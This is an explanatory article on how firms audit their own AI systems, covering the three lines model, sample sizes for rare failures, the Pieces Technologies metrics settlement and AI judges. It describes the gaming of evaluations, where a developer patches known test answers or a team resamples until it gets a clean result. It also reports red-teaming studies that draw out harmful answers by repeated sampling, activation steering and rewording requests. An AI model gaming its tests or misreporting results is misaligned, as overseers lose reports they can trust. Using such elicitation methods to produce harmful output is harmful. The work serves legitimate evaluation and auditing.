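# How firms audit their own AI systems: output sampling, risk documentation and data accountability

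## What it means for a firm to audit its own AI system

An AI audit systematically checks an AI system, and how a firm builds and runs it, against stated rules. Outsiders carry out some audits. In others, the firm's employees examine systems that their colleagues built or bought, hoping to find harm before customers, journalists or regulators do.

Firms that audit their own AI examine the *deployed system*, meaning the model in use on real cases together with the prompts, data, software and people around it. A fault outside the model can hurt someone even when the model is sound. An *output* is one thing the system produces, such as an answer, a score, a decision or an action. *Harm* means damage to individuals, groups or society. Firms also worry about lawsuits and bad press, but Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, treats those risks separately because private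 and public interests only occasionally coincide.

Suppose a consumer lender runs an assistant, built on a language model, that answers 1,000,000 customer questions a month. Most are routine, but 2% of them, or 20,000 a month, come from customers who cannot pay what they owe. If the assistant tells one of these customers that no payment plan exists when one does, she may never apply for it, and may default on a loan she could have kept up. If the assistant answers 99% of all questions correctly, it still gives 10,000 wrong answers a month. The 99% figure is consistent with all of them going to customers who cannot pay, in which case half of those customers' questions would get a wrong answer. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with an example borrowed from environmental studies, that a power plant can be consistently productive while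 it pollutes.

### Tests, audits and assurance

In a *test*, someone compares a new or existing output of the system with a rule. An *audit* covers processes as well as outputs. Raji and colleagues cite the definition from IEEE, an engineering standards body: "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to the applicable regulations, plans and procedures. A tester at the lender checks whether the assistant describes the payment plan correctly. An auditor also checks who decided what counts as correct, how many answers the testers looked at, and whether anyone fixed the wrong ones.

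The board receives *assurance* at the end of an internal audit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) define assurance as evidence-backed statements that a firm's governance, risk management and controls are effective. Auditors need a minimum level of access to give "reasonable" assurance. With less, they can give only "limited" assurance.

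Developers also test their systems, usually before anyone else does. Unlike auditors, they judge their own work and answer to managers who may want the product released. *Internal audit* in the strict sense is a standing function inside the firm that is independent of the teams it examines and reports to the board. Schuett warns against confusing it with any audit that happens to take place in-house. The two are easy to confuse because Raji and colleagues use the same term for a dedicated team of employees who work with the product team before launch. Such a team may do excellent work, but if its head answers to the head of product, the board still lacks an independent source to tell it when the head of product is wrong.

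| | Developer's own testing | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The team that builds or runs the system | A function independent of that team | A separate firm, research group, civil-society body or officially designated assessor |
| Who hears the result | The team's managers | The board, and management | The client, a regulator or the public |
| What they can usually see | Nearly everything | Data, logs, staff and past decisions | Often only outputs |
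| Main weakness | The team marks its own work | Auditors share an employer with the people they examine | Little access, and often a late start |

Much published work uses the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components fit into larger systems, found that over half of the documents specified no auditor role and that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. It concluded that these audits resemble evaluations more closely than they resemble formal audits. Because the counts come from published documents, they are better evidence of how immature the methods are than of what firms do in private.

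### The three lines

Firms in finance, aviation and many other industries divide risk management among three groups, which the audit profession calls "lines". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, maintains the standard description. It issued a new version on July 8, 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) reports for the accounting firm CRI, in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, that the revision kept the core structure.

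At the lender, the first line is the team that runs the assistant. It owns the risk, writes the prompts, monitors the answers, fixes faults and reports on how much risk remains. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who supply expertise the team lacks, for instance on consumer-credit law, draft policies and templates, and challenge the team when its controls look weak. They are still part of management, and the IIA's earlier text, from 2020, described their work as "never fully independent" of it, whoever they report to. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both groups. All three groups work at the same time rather than in sequence.

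Under the IIA's 2020 model, internal audit's independence depends on several arrangements. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, who heads the function, and the two can meet without managers present. Auditors have free access to the people, resources and data they need. They make no management decisions and do not give assurance on activities they recently ran.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, sets out a similar division of labor for makers of the largest AI models. Firms that sign the code define who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance about it. One way to satisfy the code is to assign the support and monitoring to an executive who has no responsibility for research or product development. A lender that only uses someone else's model has no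 such code to sign, but it can copy the arrangement.

In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those familiar with the three-line model said their organization followed it. Schuett found no public sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted it, although the big companies had internal audit functions.

Critics of the three lines model also raise reasonable objections. Firms often reward product teams for profit rather than caution. Risk staff may be too close to those teams, or know too little about the technology, to challenge them. With three groups sharing responsibility, each can assume that another is handling a problem. Risk staff may also not realize that they see only what the product team chooses to show them. Schuett replies that these shortcomings are real but don't invalidate the model,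 and that much depends on how a firm implements it. That is plausible, though Schuett also found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) concludes that auditors should examine whether the three lines work.

The worry about information seems well founded. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. Only 9% reported a mature effort to coordinate assurance across their organization, and 60% of organizations had not started or were at an early stage. A firm can share information without a formal program, so the survey probably overstates the problem somewhat.

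### Where the practices came from

Internal audit has been a discipline since the 1930s, and finance did much to shape it. Raji and colleagues recount that when firms began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer". In the 1970s, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new US law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, spurred companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. Aerospace engineers contributed traceability, the practice of linking each design requirement to its source. They also made wide use of failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists in advance the ways a design could fail. For medical devices, US rules as they stood in 2020 required manufacturers to document every stage of a device's design and keep the evidence in a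 "design history file", with a hazard analysis that they updated as new risks emerged. Raji and colleagues credit such practices with dramatic gains in safety. But documentation does not guarantee safety. Gomez and colleagues note that in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, audits revealed a systematic failure to follow documented procedures.

Researchers carried these ideas into AI between 2018 and 2020. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial facial-analysis systems from the outside and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Proposals from the same period introduced the *datasheet*, a short standard document that describes a dataset's origin, contents and proper uses, and the *model card*, a similar document that describes a model's intended use, test results and limits. Companies and governments were also publishing ethical principles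 for AI, at least 63 sets by one count, but there were few proven methods for putting them into practice. In 2020 Raji and eight co-authors at Google tried to supply one with SMACTR, a five-stage audit procedure that combined the new documents with failure analysis and other borrowed techniques. They objected to relying on outside audits mainly because these tend to come after release, when a system has already hurt people.

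### What insiders can see, and what they give up

The other reason to audit from within is access, which outside auditors often lack. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. Auditors with *black-box* access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With *white-box* access they can also inspect and retrain the model itself, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Outside-the-box* access covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the firm's own tests. As of January 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products. Firms have reasons to limit access, including protecting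 trade secrets and preventing theft of the model.

Testing only a system's outputs can mislead auditors. They cannot try every possible input, and if they see only answers, they cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. An outsider who poses as a struggling customer may well catch the lender's assistant denying that a payment plan exists, but she will not learn whether the fault lies in the model, the lender's instructions, or an outdated policy page it draws on.

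*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favorable view of black-box access and argues that it should be the minimum for any audit. Its reasons are that outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system, that queries are easy to repeat, and that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The last claim holds only if the auditor's questions resemble those of real customers and the firm has not prepared for them. Treating black-box access as a minimum is compatible with the other paper's argument that a rigorous audit needs much more.

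Gomez and colleagues sort the information internal auditors need into four kinds. Structural information, such as organization charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to decide. Procedural information shows how the controls should work. Operational information, from interviews and incident records, shows what staff actually do. Technical information, such as system logs and test results, shows what the system did. Without operational information, auditors can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. Even internal auditors do not always have full access. If a lender rents its model from a supplier, for example, its own auditors may have only black-box access to the model, even though they can read every prompt, log and complaint around it.

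In exchange for this access, internal auditors give up independence, or at least the appearance of it. Outsiders may regard an in-house audit as "marking one's own homework", as Gomez and colleagues put it. The suspicion has some basis. An auditor who recently moved from a technical team may end up examining controls she helped design, and Schuett notes that observers in other industries have accused internal auditors of siding with management and stepping in too late. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that firms seldom tell outsiders what their internal audits found, which leaves the public with little reason to trust them. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that involve non-public information. Schuett, like Raji and colleagues, treats the two kinds of audit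 as complements, partly because the records that insiders create give outsiders something to examine.

### How the parts feed one another

At the lender, the work would ideally run in a loop. Before release, staff record in the *risk file* that customers who cannot pay might get wrong advice. This file holds all the documents on the system's purpose, risks, tests, safeguards and approvals. Because staff recorded this risk, testers sample those 20,000 questions separately and calculate how many to read. They find an answer that wrongly states that no payment plan exists. An engineer follows the *data lineage*, the record that links an output to the data and versions behind it, and finds that the answer came from an outdated policy page. The firm opens a *finding*, a documented fault with an owner and a deadline. The team replaces the page, tests again and amends the risk file so that the next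 sample covers the same weak spot. Some months later, internal auditors check that these steps took place and report any that were missed to the board. Each step relies on the one before. Without the entry in the risk file, testers would not draw the separate sample, and without the lineage, the team may correct one answer but leave the page that produced it.

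## How many outputs to test, and what a sample can prove

The lender's testers can't read 1,000,000 answers a month, so they read a sample and use it to estimate the *failure rate*, the share of outputs that break a stated rule or cause a stated harm. How many answers they need depends mostly on how rare the failure is, and rarer failures require much larger samples.

### From a rule to a count

Testers first write down what counts as a failure, and the result can depend heavily on this choice. Stanford (2026) reported on a pilot of MedAgentBrief, a system that drafts hospital discharge summaries. Feedback on 100 summaries identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations (invented content) in 2%. Physicians also rated the potential for harm in 110 summaries as mild in 21, moderate in one and severe in none. The system's failure rate is therefore about 25% if a failure means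 an omission, or 0% if it means the potential for severe harm.

At the lender, two readers can apply the rule "the answer denies a payment plan that the customer qualifies for" in the same way, but they will disagree about "the answer is unhelpful". The testers should fix the rule before they read any answers, because a borderline answer may tempt them to change it. Readers will still misjudge some answers, and sampling calculations don't account for these mistakes. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator for company auditors, contains the same reservation. Strictly speaking, evaluating a sample concerns only whether it includes existing errors in proportion, "not ... the auditor's treatment of such items".

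Next the testers choose the *sampling frame*, the full set of outputs or inputs from which they will draw. For the lender this could be every answer the assistant gave in October. They draw from it with a random number generator, so that every answer has the same chance of selection. The latest 600 answers would not be a random sample, nor would 600 answers that customers complained about. Drawing whole conversations instead of single answers can make a sample of the same size less informative. Suppose the testers draw 100 conversations and read all six answers in each. If the answers within a conversation tend to be all right or all wrong, those 600 answers may provide little more information than 100 drawn individually.

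Firms then count the failures and state an *upper confidence bound*, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the sample at a stated level of confidence. At 95% confidence, the bound falls below the true rate in at most 5% of samples.

### The rule of three

The simplest case is a sample with no failures. If a share p of all answers is wrong, a randomly drawn answer is correct with probability 1 − p, and n such answers are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a guide from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, uses the same calculation to give the chance of finding at least one violation as 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the violation rate.

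To get the bound, the testers look for the failure rate at which a clean sample would have a probability of just 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback trace it to papers from 1981 and 1983 and describe it as very accurate for large n. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives 9.5% rather than 10% for 30 answers. For 600 answers, the rule and the exact bound both round to 0.5%.

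Medicine has used the rule for decades, because a surgeon who has never had a serious complication is in much the same position as a tester who has found no failures in a sample. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of operations.

If the lender's testers draw 600 answers uniformly at random from the month's traffic and find nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be 0.5%, or 5,000 bad answers a month. For the Stanford ratings, the rule gives an upper limit of 2.7% on the rate of severe harm, if the 110 summaries were a random sample of the system's work. A hospital that produced 10,000 summaries a year could therefore have up to 270 severe cases and still be consistent with the pilot.

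The lender's true number of bad answers may well be zero, so it would be a mistake to treat the ceiling of 5,000 as a best guess and budget for it. Winkler and colleagues favor combining a clean sample with what the analyst already knows, in the form of an "informative prior". This seems sensible for a lender with eleven clean months behind it. It is harder in an audit, because someone has to supply the prior, and the people who know the most about the system are often the ones who built it.

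### When the sample contains failures

Once the testers find failures, they need a more general method. The standard one is an interval that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the outputs of language models. For x failures in n answers, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. In symbols, it is the value of p that solves

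Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summing over k from 0 to x

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The lower limit is the rate at which x or *more* failures would have a probability of 2.5%, so the sum runs from x to n instead. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation to it. In practice it errs on the side of caution and covers the true rate at least 95% of the time.

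With no failures, the upper limit becomes 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the two-sided interval splits its 5% risk of error between the two ends. For 600 answers with no failures, the "95% bound" is 0.5% or 0.6%, depending on which formula is used, and a careful firm records its choice in the risk file.

Accountants have long had printed tables for the one-sided version. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces one from the audit guide of the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants. The title is the auditor's way of specifying 95% confidence. Some of its bounds are:

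| Items read | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 6 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

One failure in 300 raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. To get back to 1.0%, the testers would have to read 200 more answers without finding another failure.

Showing that a rate lies below some limit takes a fairly small sample when the true rate is far below the limit, and a very large one when the two are close. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates the sample sizes for a population in which 1% of animals have a bad outcome. An inspector who wants a 95% bound of 1.1% should expect to examine 29,799 animals. For a bound of 1.05% the number rises to 113,244, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample needed.

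### Sampling the rare group separately

Suppose 20,000 of the assistant's 1,000,000 answers go to customers who cannot pay, and it gets 2% of those wrong and everything else right. That makes 400 wrong answers, a failure rate of 0.04%. A uniform sample of 600 answers would include, on average, only 12 to customers who cannot pay, and the probability that it contains no wrong answers is 0.9996⁶⁰⁰, or about 79%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the testers would have to read about 7,500 answers.

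Firms do much better with a *stratified sample*, which they draw separately from defined groups of cases to cover the rare but serious ones. If they sample only the 20,000 answers to customers who cannot pay, 149 are enough for the same 95% chance. The PCAOB says careful design can achieve an objective with a smaller sample, and here the sample is fifty times smaller.

Say the testers read 300 answers from this group and find 6 wrong. The Clopper-Pearson interval then runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which is roughly 150 to 860 wrong answers a month. (The accountants' table has 4.0% for the same count because it is one-sided.) The interval is wide, but the lender doesn't need a narrower one to decide what to do, because even at the low end the assistant is misleading about 150 people a month who are already in trouble.

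The testers cannot simply pool the groups afterwards. If they also read 300 routine answers and found nothing wrong, pooling would give 6 failures in 600, a rate of 1%. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives 0.04%. Finding no failures in 300 routine answers is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% among routine questions, which would be 9,800 failures a month. By splitting its effort, the lender learns less about routine questions than it would from a uniform sample, but this is probably worthwhile if most routine mistakes concern things like opening hours.

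A stratified sample works only if the lender can tell which questions belong in the group, and many customers who cannot pay never say so. The lender will find more of them by checking for missed payments than by searching for keywords, but will still overlook customers who are about to miss a payment for the first time.

Testing more groups also raises the chance that at least one result is wrong. Drug-safety analysts can apply the rule of three to age and sex groups separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, and a lender could do the same for language, region or type of loan. But if the lender calculates twenty independent bounds at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64%. To keep that chance to 5%, it would set each bound at 99.75% confidence. This raises each bound from 3/n to about 6/n, so the lender would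 have to read twice as many outputs to get the same bound.

A team can get the result it wants by drawing samples repeatedly. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, a sample of 600 outputs will contain no failures about 5% of the time. A team that draws ten such samples has a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures, which it can then report. An auditor should ask for every sample the team drew, including the ones it abandoned.

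### Discovery sampling in financial audit

Financial auditors call this kind of search discovery sampling. AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* describes it as a method for errors that the auditor expects to be quite rare. The auditor chooses a confidence level and the lowest error rate that would be unacceptable, then calculates the sample size from these and the size of the population. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor concludes that the true rate is below the unacceptable one. A single error rules out that conclusion. The calculation is the rule of three in reverse. For an unacceptable rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the auditor needs 299 items with no errors.

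The size of the population has little effect on the sample needed unless the population is small. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, from a US national laboratory, applies the method to surfaces that inspectors divide into grid cells. It uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for each inspected cell leaving one fewer to inspect. Suppose the lender has a group of only 400 answers, and 4 of them are wrong. The testers then need 211 answers rather than 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. The correction is trivial in a population of 20,000 and makes no practical difference in one of 1,000,000. A lender with ten times the traffic would need essentially the same sample for the same bound, but each tenth of a percent would represent ten times as many customers.

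Auditors faced the problem of error-free samples long before AI. When accounting records contain few errors, a sample may contain none, according to a National Academies account of statistics in auditing. Kenneth Stringer of Deloitte, Haskins & Sells investigated whether statistical sampling could work in the firm's audits and presented some of his results to statisticians in 1963.

The analogy is imperfect. An accountant can measure each error in money and add the errors up, while the lender has no common unit for a wrong opening time and a missed payment plan. An accountant also usually audits a year that has already ended. If the lender read every answer from October, it would know October's failure rate without sampling error, but it would still have to estimate November's.

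### A claim of one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm, sells software that drafts clinical summaries for hospitals. In a press release from August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) reported a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% and more than 1 million summaries. Its chief executive added that the firm was on track for less than one error in 1 million. The firm also came to advertise a severe rate of less than 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the 2023 figure. (One line of the 2023 release gives the rate as "<.001", which is 0.1%. With a percent sign after it, the same number would be 1 in 100,000. This may be a coincidence, but it shows how easily a reader could be out by a factor of 100.)

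By the rule of three, a claim of less than 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence requires about 300,000 reviewed summaries without a single severe error. If the reviewers find one, the requirement rises to about 474,000. If a clinician needs five minutes to check a summary against the patient's record, 300,000 reviews take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. The 2023 claim would require only about 3,000 clean reviews, which a firm could easily complete. The goal of one in 1 million would require 3 million, far more than the number of summaries the system had written, according to the release.

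Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But a summary counts toward the 300,000 only if someone checked it, and a doctor who reads one on a ward round and does not complain may not have compared it with the record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that readers of any report of zero events ask how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long.

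The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces in 2024. His office alleged that its investigation had "found that these metrics were likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals. Fierce Healthcare reports that the agreement, called an assurance of voluntary compliance, imposes no financial penalty and that Pieces denies any wrongdoing in it. The agreement requires the firm to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and to tell customers how the products are meant to be used and what harm they could cause. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that the attorney general can rescind it after one.

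Pieces also said that the press release misrepresented the agreement, and that it had been developing a way to classify the risk of hallucinations because the industry lacked one. The settlement therefore does not establish the true rate. To check the advertised figure, a hospital would need to know how the firm defined "severe", how many summaries reviewers examined, how the firm selected those summaries, and how many severe errors the reviewers found.

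### One question, many answers

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called *temperature*, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Testers who ask each question on a fixed list only once can therefore miss errors. If 5,000 customers a month ask how to defer a payment, and the assistant gets it wrong once in 1,000 times, about five customers a month get a wrong answer. A tester who asks the question once has a 99.9% chance of getting a right one. Sampling live traffic avoids this problem, because each logged answer is a random draw of both a question and a reply to it.

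*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests to which a model sometimes responds harmfully. The study gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks to get around their safety training. It first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most probable next word, and then drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0. An *AI judge*, a model that decides whether another model's output is a failure, scored every answer. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of models also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer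 than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of answers per request passed 1,000.

The experiment changed the randomness setting as well as the number of answers, so repetition does not account for the whole gap. The judge's mistakes also accumulate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of safe requests sampled 10,000 times each. But the arithmetic alone shows that one clean answer is weak evidence about a question that thousands of people will ask.

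### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a model fails once in 10,000 answers to some question, a sample of 500 answers will contain no failures about 95% of the time. When it does contain none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6%, which is sixty times the true rate. Angell and colleagues address this with *importance sampling*, an established technique for estimating how often rare events occur. They alter the model so that it fails often, draw answers from the altered version, and correct for the change by weighting each answer. The weight is the probability that the original model would produce the answer divided by the probability that the altered one would. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of answers drawn.

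Suppose the lender's assistant denies the payment plan once in 10,000 answers, and an altered version does so half the time. Of 500 answers from the altered version, about 250 deny the plan. If each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original, each has a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, which is the original's rate. In practice, weights vary from answer to answer, and a few large ones can make the estimate unstable. The altered model should therefore resemble the original as closely as possible while still failing often.

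The researchers alter the model with a technique called activation steering. They average its internal activations over a set of unsafe examples and over a set of safe ones, then add a multiple of the difference to its activations while it writes. To keep the result close to the original, they either blend the two models' word probabilities or have the altered model write only the opening and the original write the rest. They choose the settings with an automatic search on 10% of the requests.

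With 1,000 answers per request, importance sampling gave estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also tested it on innocent but leading questions that can prompt a model to flatter the user or make things up, which is closer to the lender's problem. It did at least as well as ordinary sampling on these questions, and its advantage was greatest where failures were rarest.

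The comparison is weakest at the lowest failure rates, where the method would be most useful. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, that result is compatible with any failure rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If only one is harmful, the range is about 0.0003% to 0.06%. So even 10,000 ordinary answers cannot confirm an estimated failure rate of one in a million. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a lender that rents its model could not use it without the supplier's help.

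Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, which may be the most useful result for a firm that cannot use the method. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, with roughly the same meaning. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of answering it harmfully. The chance rose to 19% when the rewrite asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". This was the worst of 25 versions, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but some rewrites did shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. A tester who can collect only 1,000 answers should probably use many of them to try different phrasings instead of asking the same question 1,000 times.

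Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the worst case among new requests. If a share F of requests has a failure probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests has one at or above it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of the rewritten requests, and their forecasts for the other 70% were good. But they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes this an easier test than forecasting for customers with new kinds of problems.

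Nazeri and colleagues look for a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of failure instead of an estimate. For a fixed question, all the answers a model could give form a tree that branches at every *token*, a word or piece of a word. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The summed probabilities of the harmful branches found so far cannot exceed the true failure probability, however much of the tree remains unexplored. The search favors branches on which the model's activations point in a harmful direction. The bound still holds if that direction is poorly chosen, but it is less useful.

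In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank, allowing each method 1,000 tokens in total. At one temperature setting, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 10% for the probability of one. The tree search proved that this probability was at least 1.3 in a million. The upper bound from sampling is therefore about 75,000 times the lower bound from the tree search. Much of that gap comes from the small token limit, which allowed only a few dozen ordinary answers.

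A guaranteed lower bound can refute a claim that a system never fails, but showing that failures are rare enough to accept takes an upper bound. The proof also depends on the definition of harm. In three of the four experiments, a short list of words determined whether an answer counted as harmful, and in one of them any answer that named Scapy, a common network analysis tool, did. The method assumes, too, that once an answer becomes harmful, nothing later in it can undo the harm. If the lender's assistant denied that a payment plan existed and corrected itself in the next sentence, the answer would still count as a failure.

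Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many times a model will answer a question before it gives an unsafe answer. If answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the first unsafe answer comes after 1/p attempts on average, so this count is another way to express the failure rate. But answers are not independent if a chatbot takes its earlier attempts into account when it regenerates a reply, as it may, or if an attacker adjusts each attempt in light of the last. Ordinary estimates of a failure rate are invalid in such cases, but the number of attempts until the first unsafe answer is still well defined.

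One way to estimate how many outputs to test comes from medical survival analysis. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, just as some questions have produced no unsafe answer when the testing budget runs out. A model predicts how many answers each question will produce before an unsafe one. A second set of questions is used to calibrate the predictions so that, for say 90% of new questions, the first unsafe answer comes no earlier than predicted. This guarantee applies to new questions overall, so the remaining 10% could all come from customers who cannot pay. It also assumes that new questions resemble the ones used for calibration.

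### Cases outside the frame, and later versions

Each bound applies only to the sampling frame. If the lender draws from its chat logs, it learns nothing about customers who gave up before asking, or about a new loan that launches next month. Attackers deliberately look for inputs that ordinary traffic does not contain, so even a million clean answers to honest customers would not bound how often a determined fraudster succeeds. A larger sample from the same logs does not fill these gaps. The lender has to widen the frame, for instance by writing test questions about the new loan before it goes on sale.

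A bound also applies only to the version of the system that produced the answers. Suppose October's 600 answers were clean, and on November 1 the supplier updates the model or a colleague edits the page about payment plans. The 0.5% ceiling still describes the October version, but the sample provides no evidence about whether the change matters. The lender can put October's questions to the new version before release. But if it replays whole conversations, the customers' later messages will still be replies to what the old version told them.

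## Deciding whether a sampled output is a failure

Someone has to decide which outputs in a sample are failures before the failure rate can be calculated. At the lender, human reviewers can judge a few hundred answers a month. For many thousands, the lender needs an AI judge and has to work out how often that judge is wrong.

### The rubric

Reviewers work from a *rubric*, a written list of questions about each output. The lender's rubric might include "Does the answer deny the customer a payment plan she qualifies for?" and "Does it leave out a deadline she needs to know?" Each question should come with example outputs for yes and no, and a note on borderline cases.

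Failures that fit none of a rubric's questions tend to be missed or misclassified. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe this problem at their own company, whose AI agent takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored test conversations on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its replies. People who read the full transcripts found 30 recurring problems, half of which, such as losing track of the cart, fell outside the rubric's categories. The judge's comments often mentioned these problems anyway. In 220 conversations, 114 comments described a fault with the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge recorded 113 of them as brand-voice problems.

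None of those comments had any effect, because the company's automatic pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores. It tested only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules. It passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

### Two reviewers and a measure of agreement

Two people can read the same rubric differently, so the lender has two reviewers judge each answer without seeing each other's verdicts. A third reviewer settles their disagreements. If the disagreements cluster around one kind of answer, the rubric is probably unclear.

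The share of answers on which the reviewers agree can look impressive when failures are rare, because they will agree on nearly all the good answers. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags something. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers each flag 6 of 300 answers, with only 2 in common. They agree on 292 answers, or 97%. Two people who each flagged 2% of answers at random would agree on 0.02² + 0.98², or 96%. Kappa is therefore (0.9733 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.32. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa only 0.59.

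A high kappa does not show the reviewers are right. If both learned the rules on payment plans from the same outdated page, they will reach the same wrong verdicts.

Reviewers' attention plausibly falls as they check more outputs. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* warns that reviewers tend to over-trust AI-written text and do worse under real workflow pressure, but only in passing and without measuring the effect. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. So review can help a great deal, although omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Neither source shows how accuracy changes between a reviewer's tenth output and her five-hundredth, so the lender would have to measure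 any decline itself. It could mix answers it already knows to be wrong into each reviewer's queue, then compare the share she catches early and late in the day.

### Harms that the output does not show

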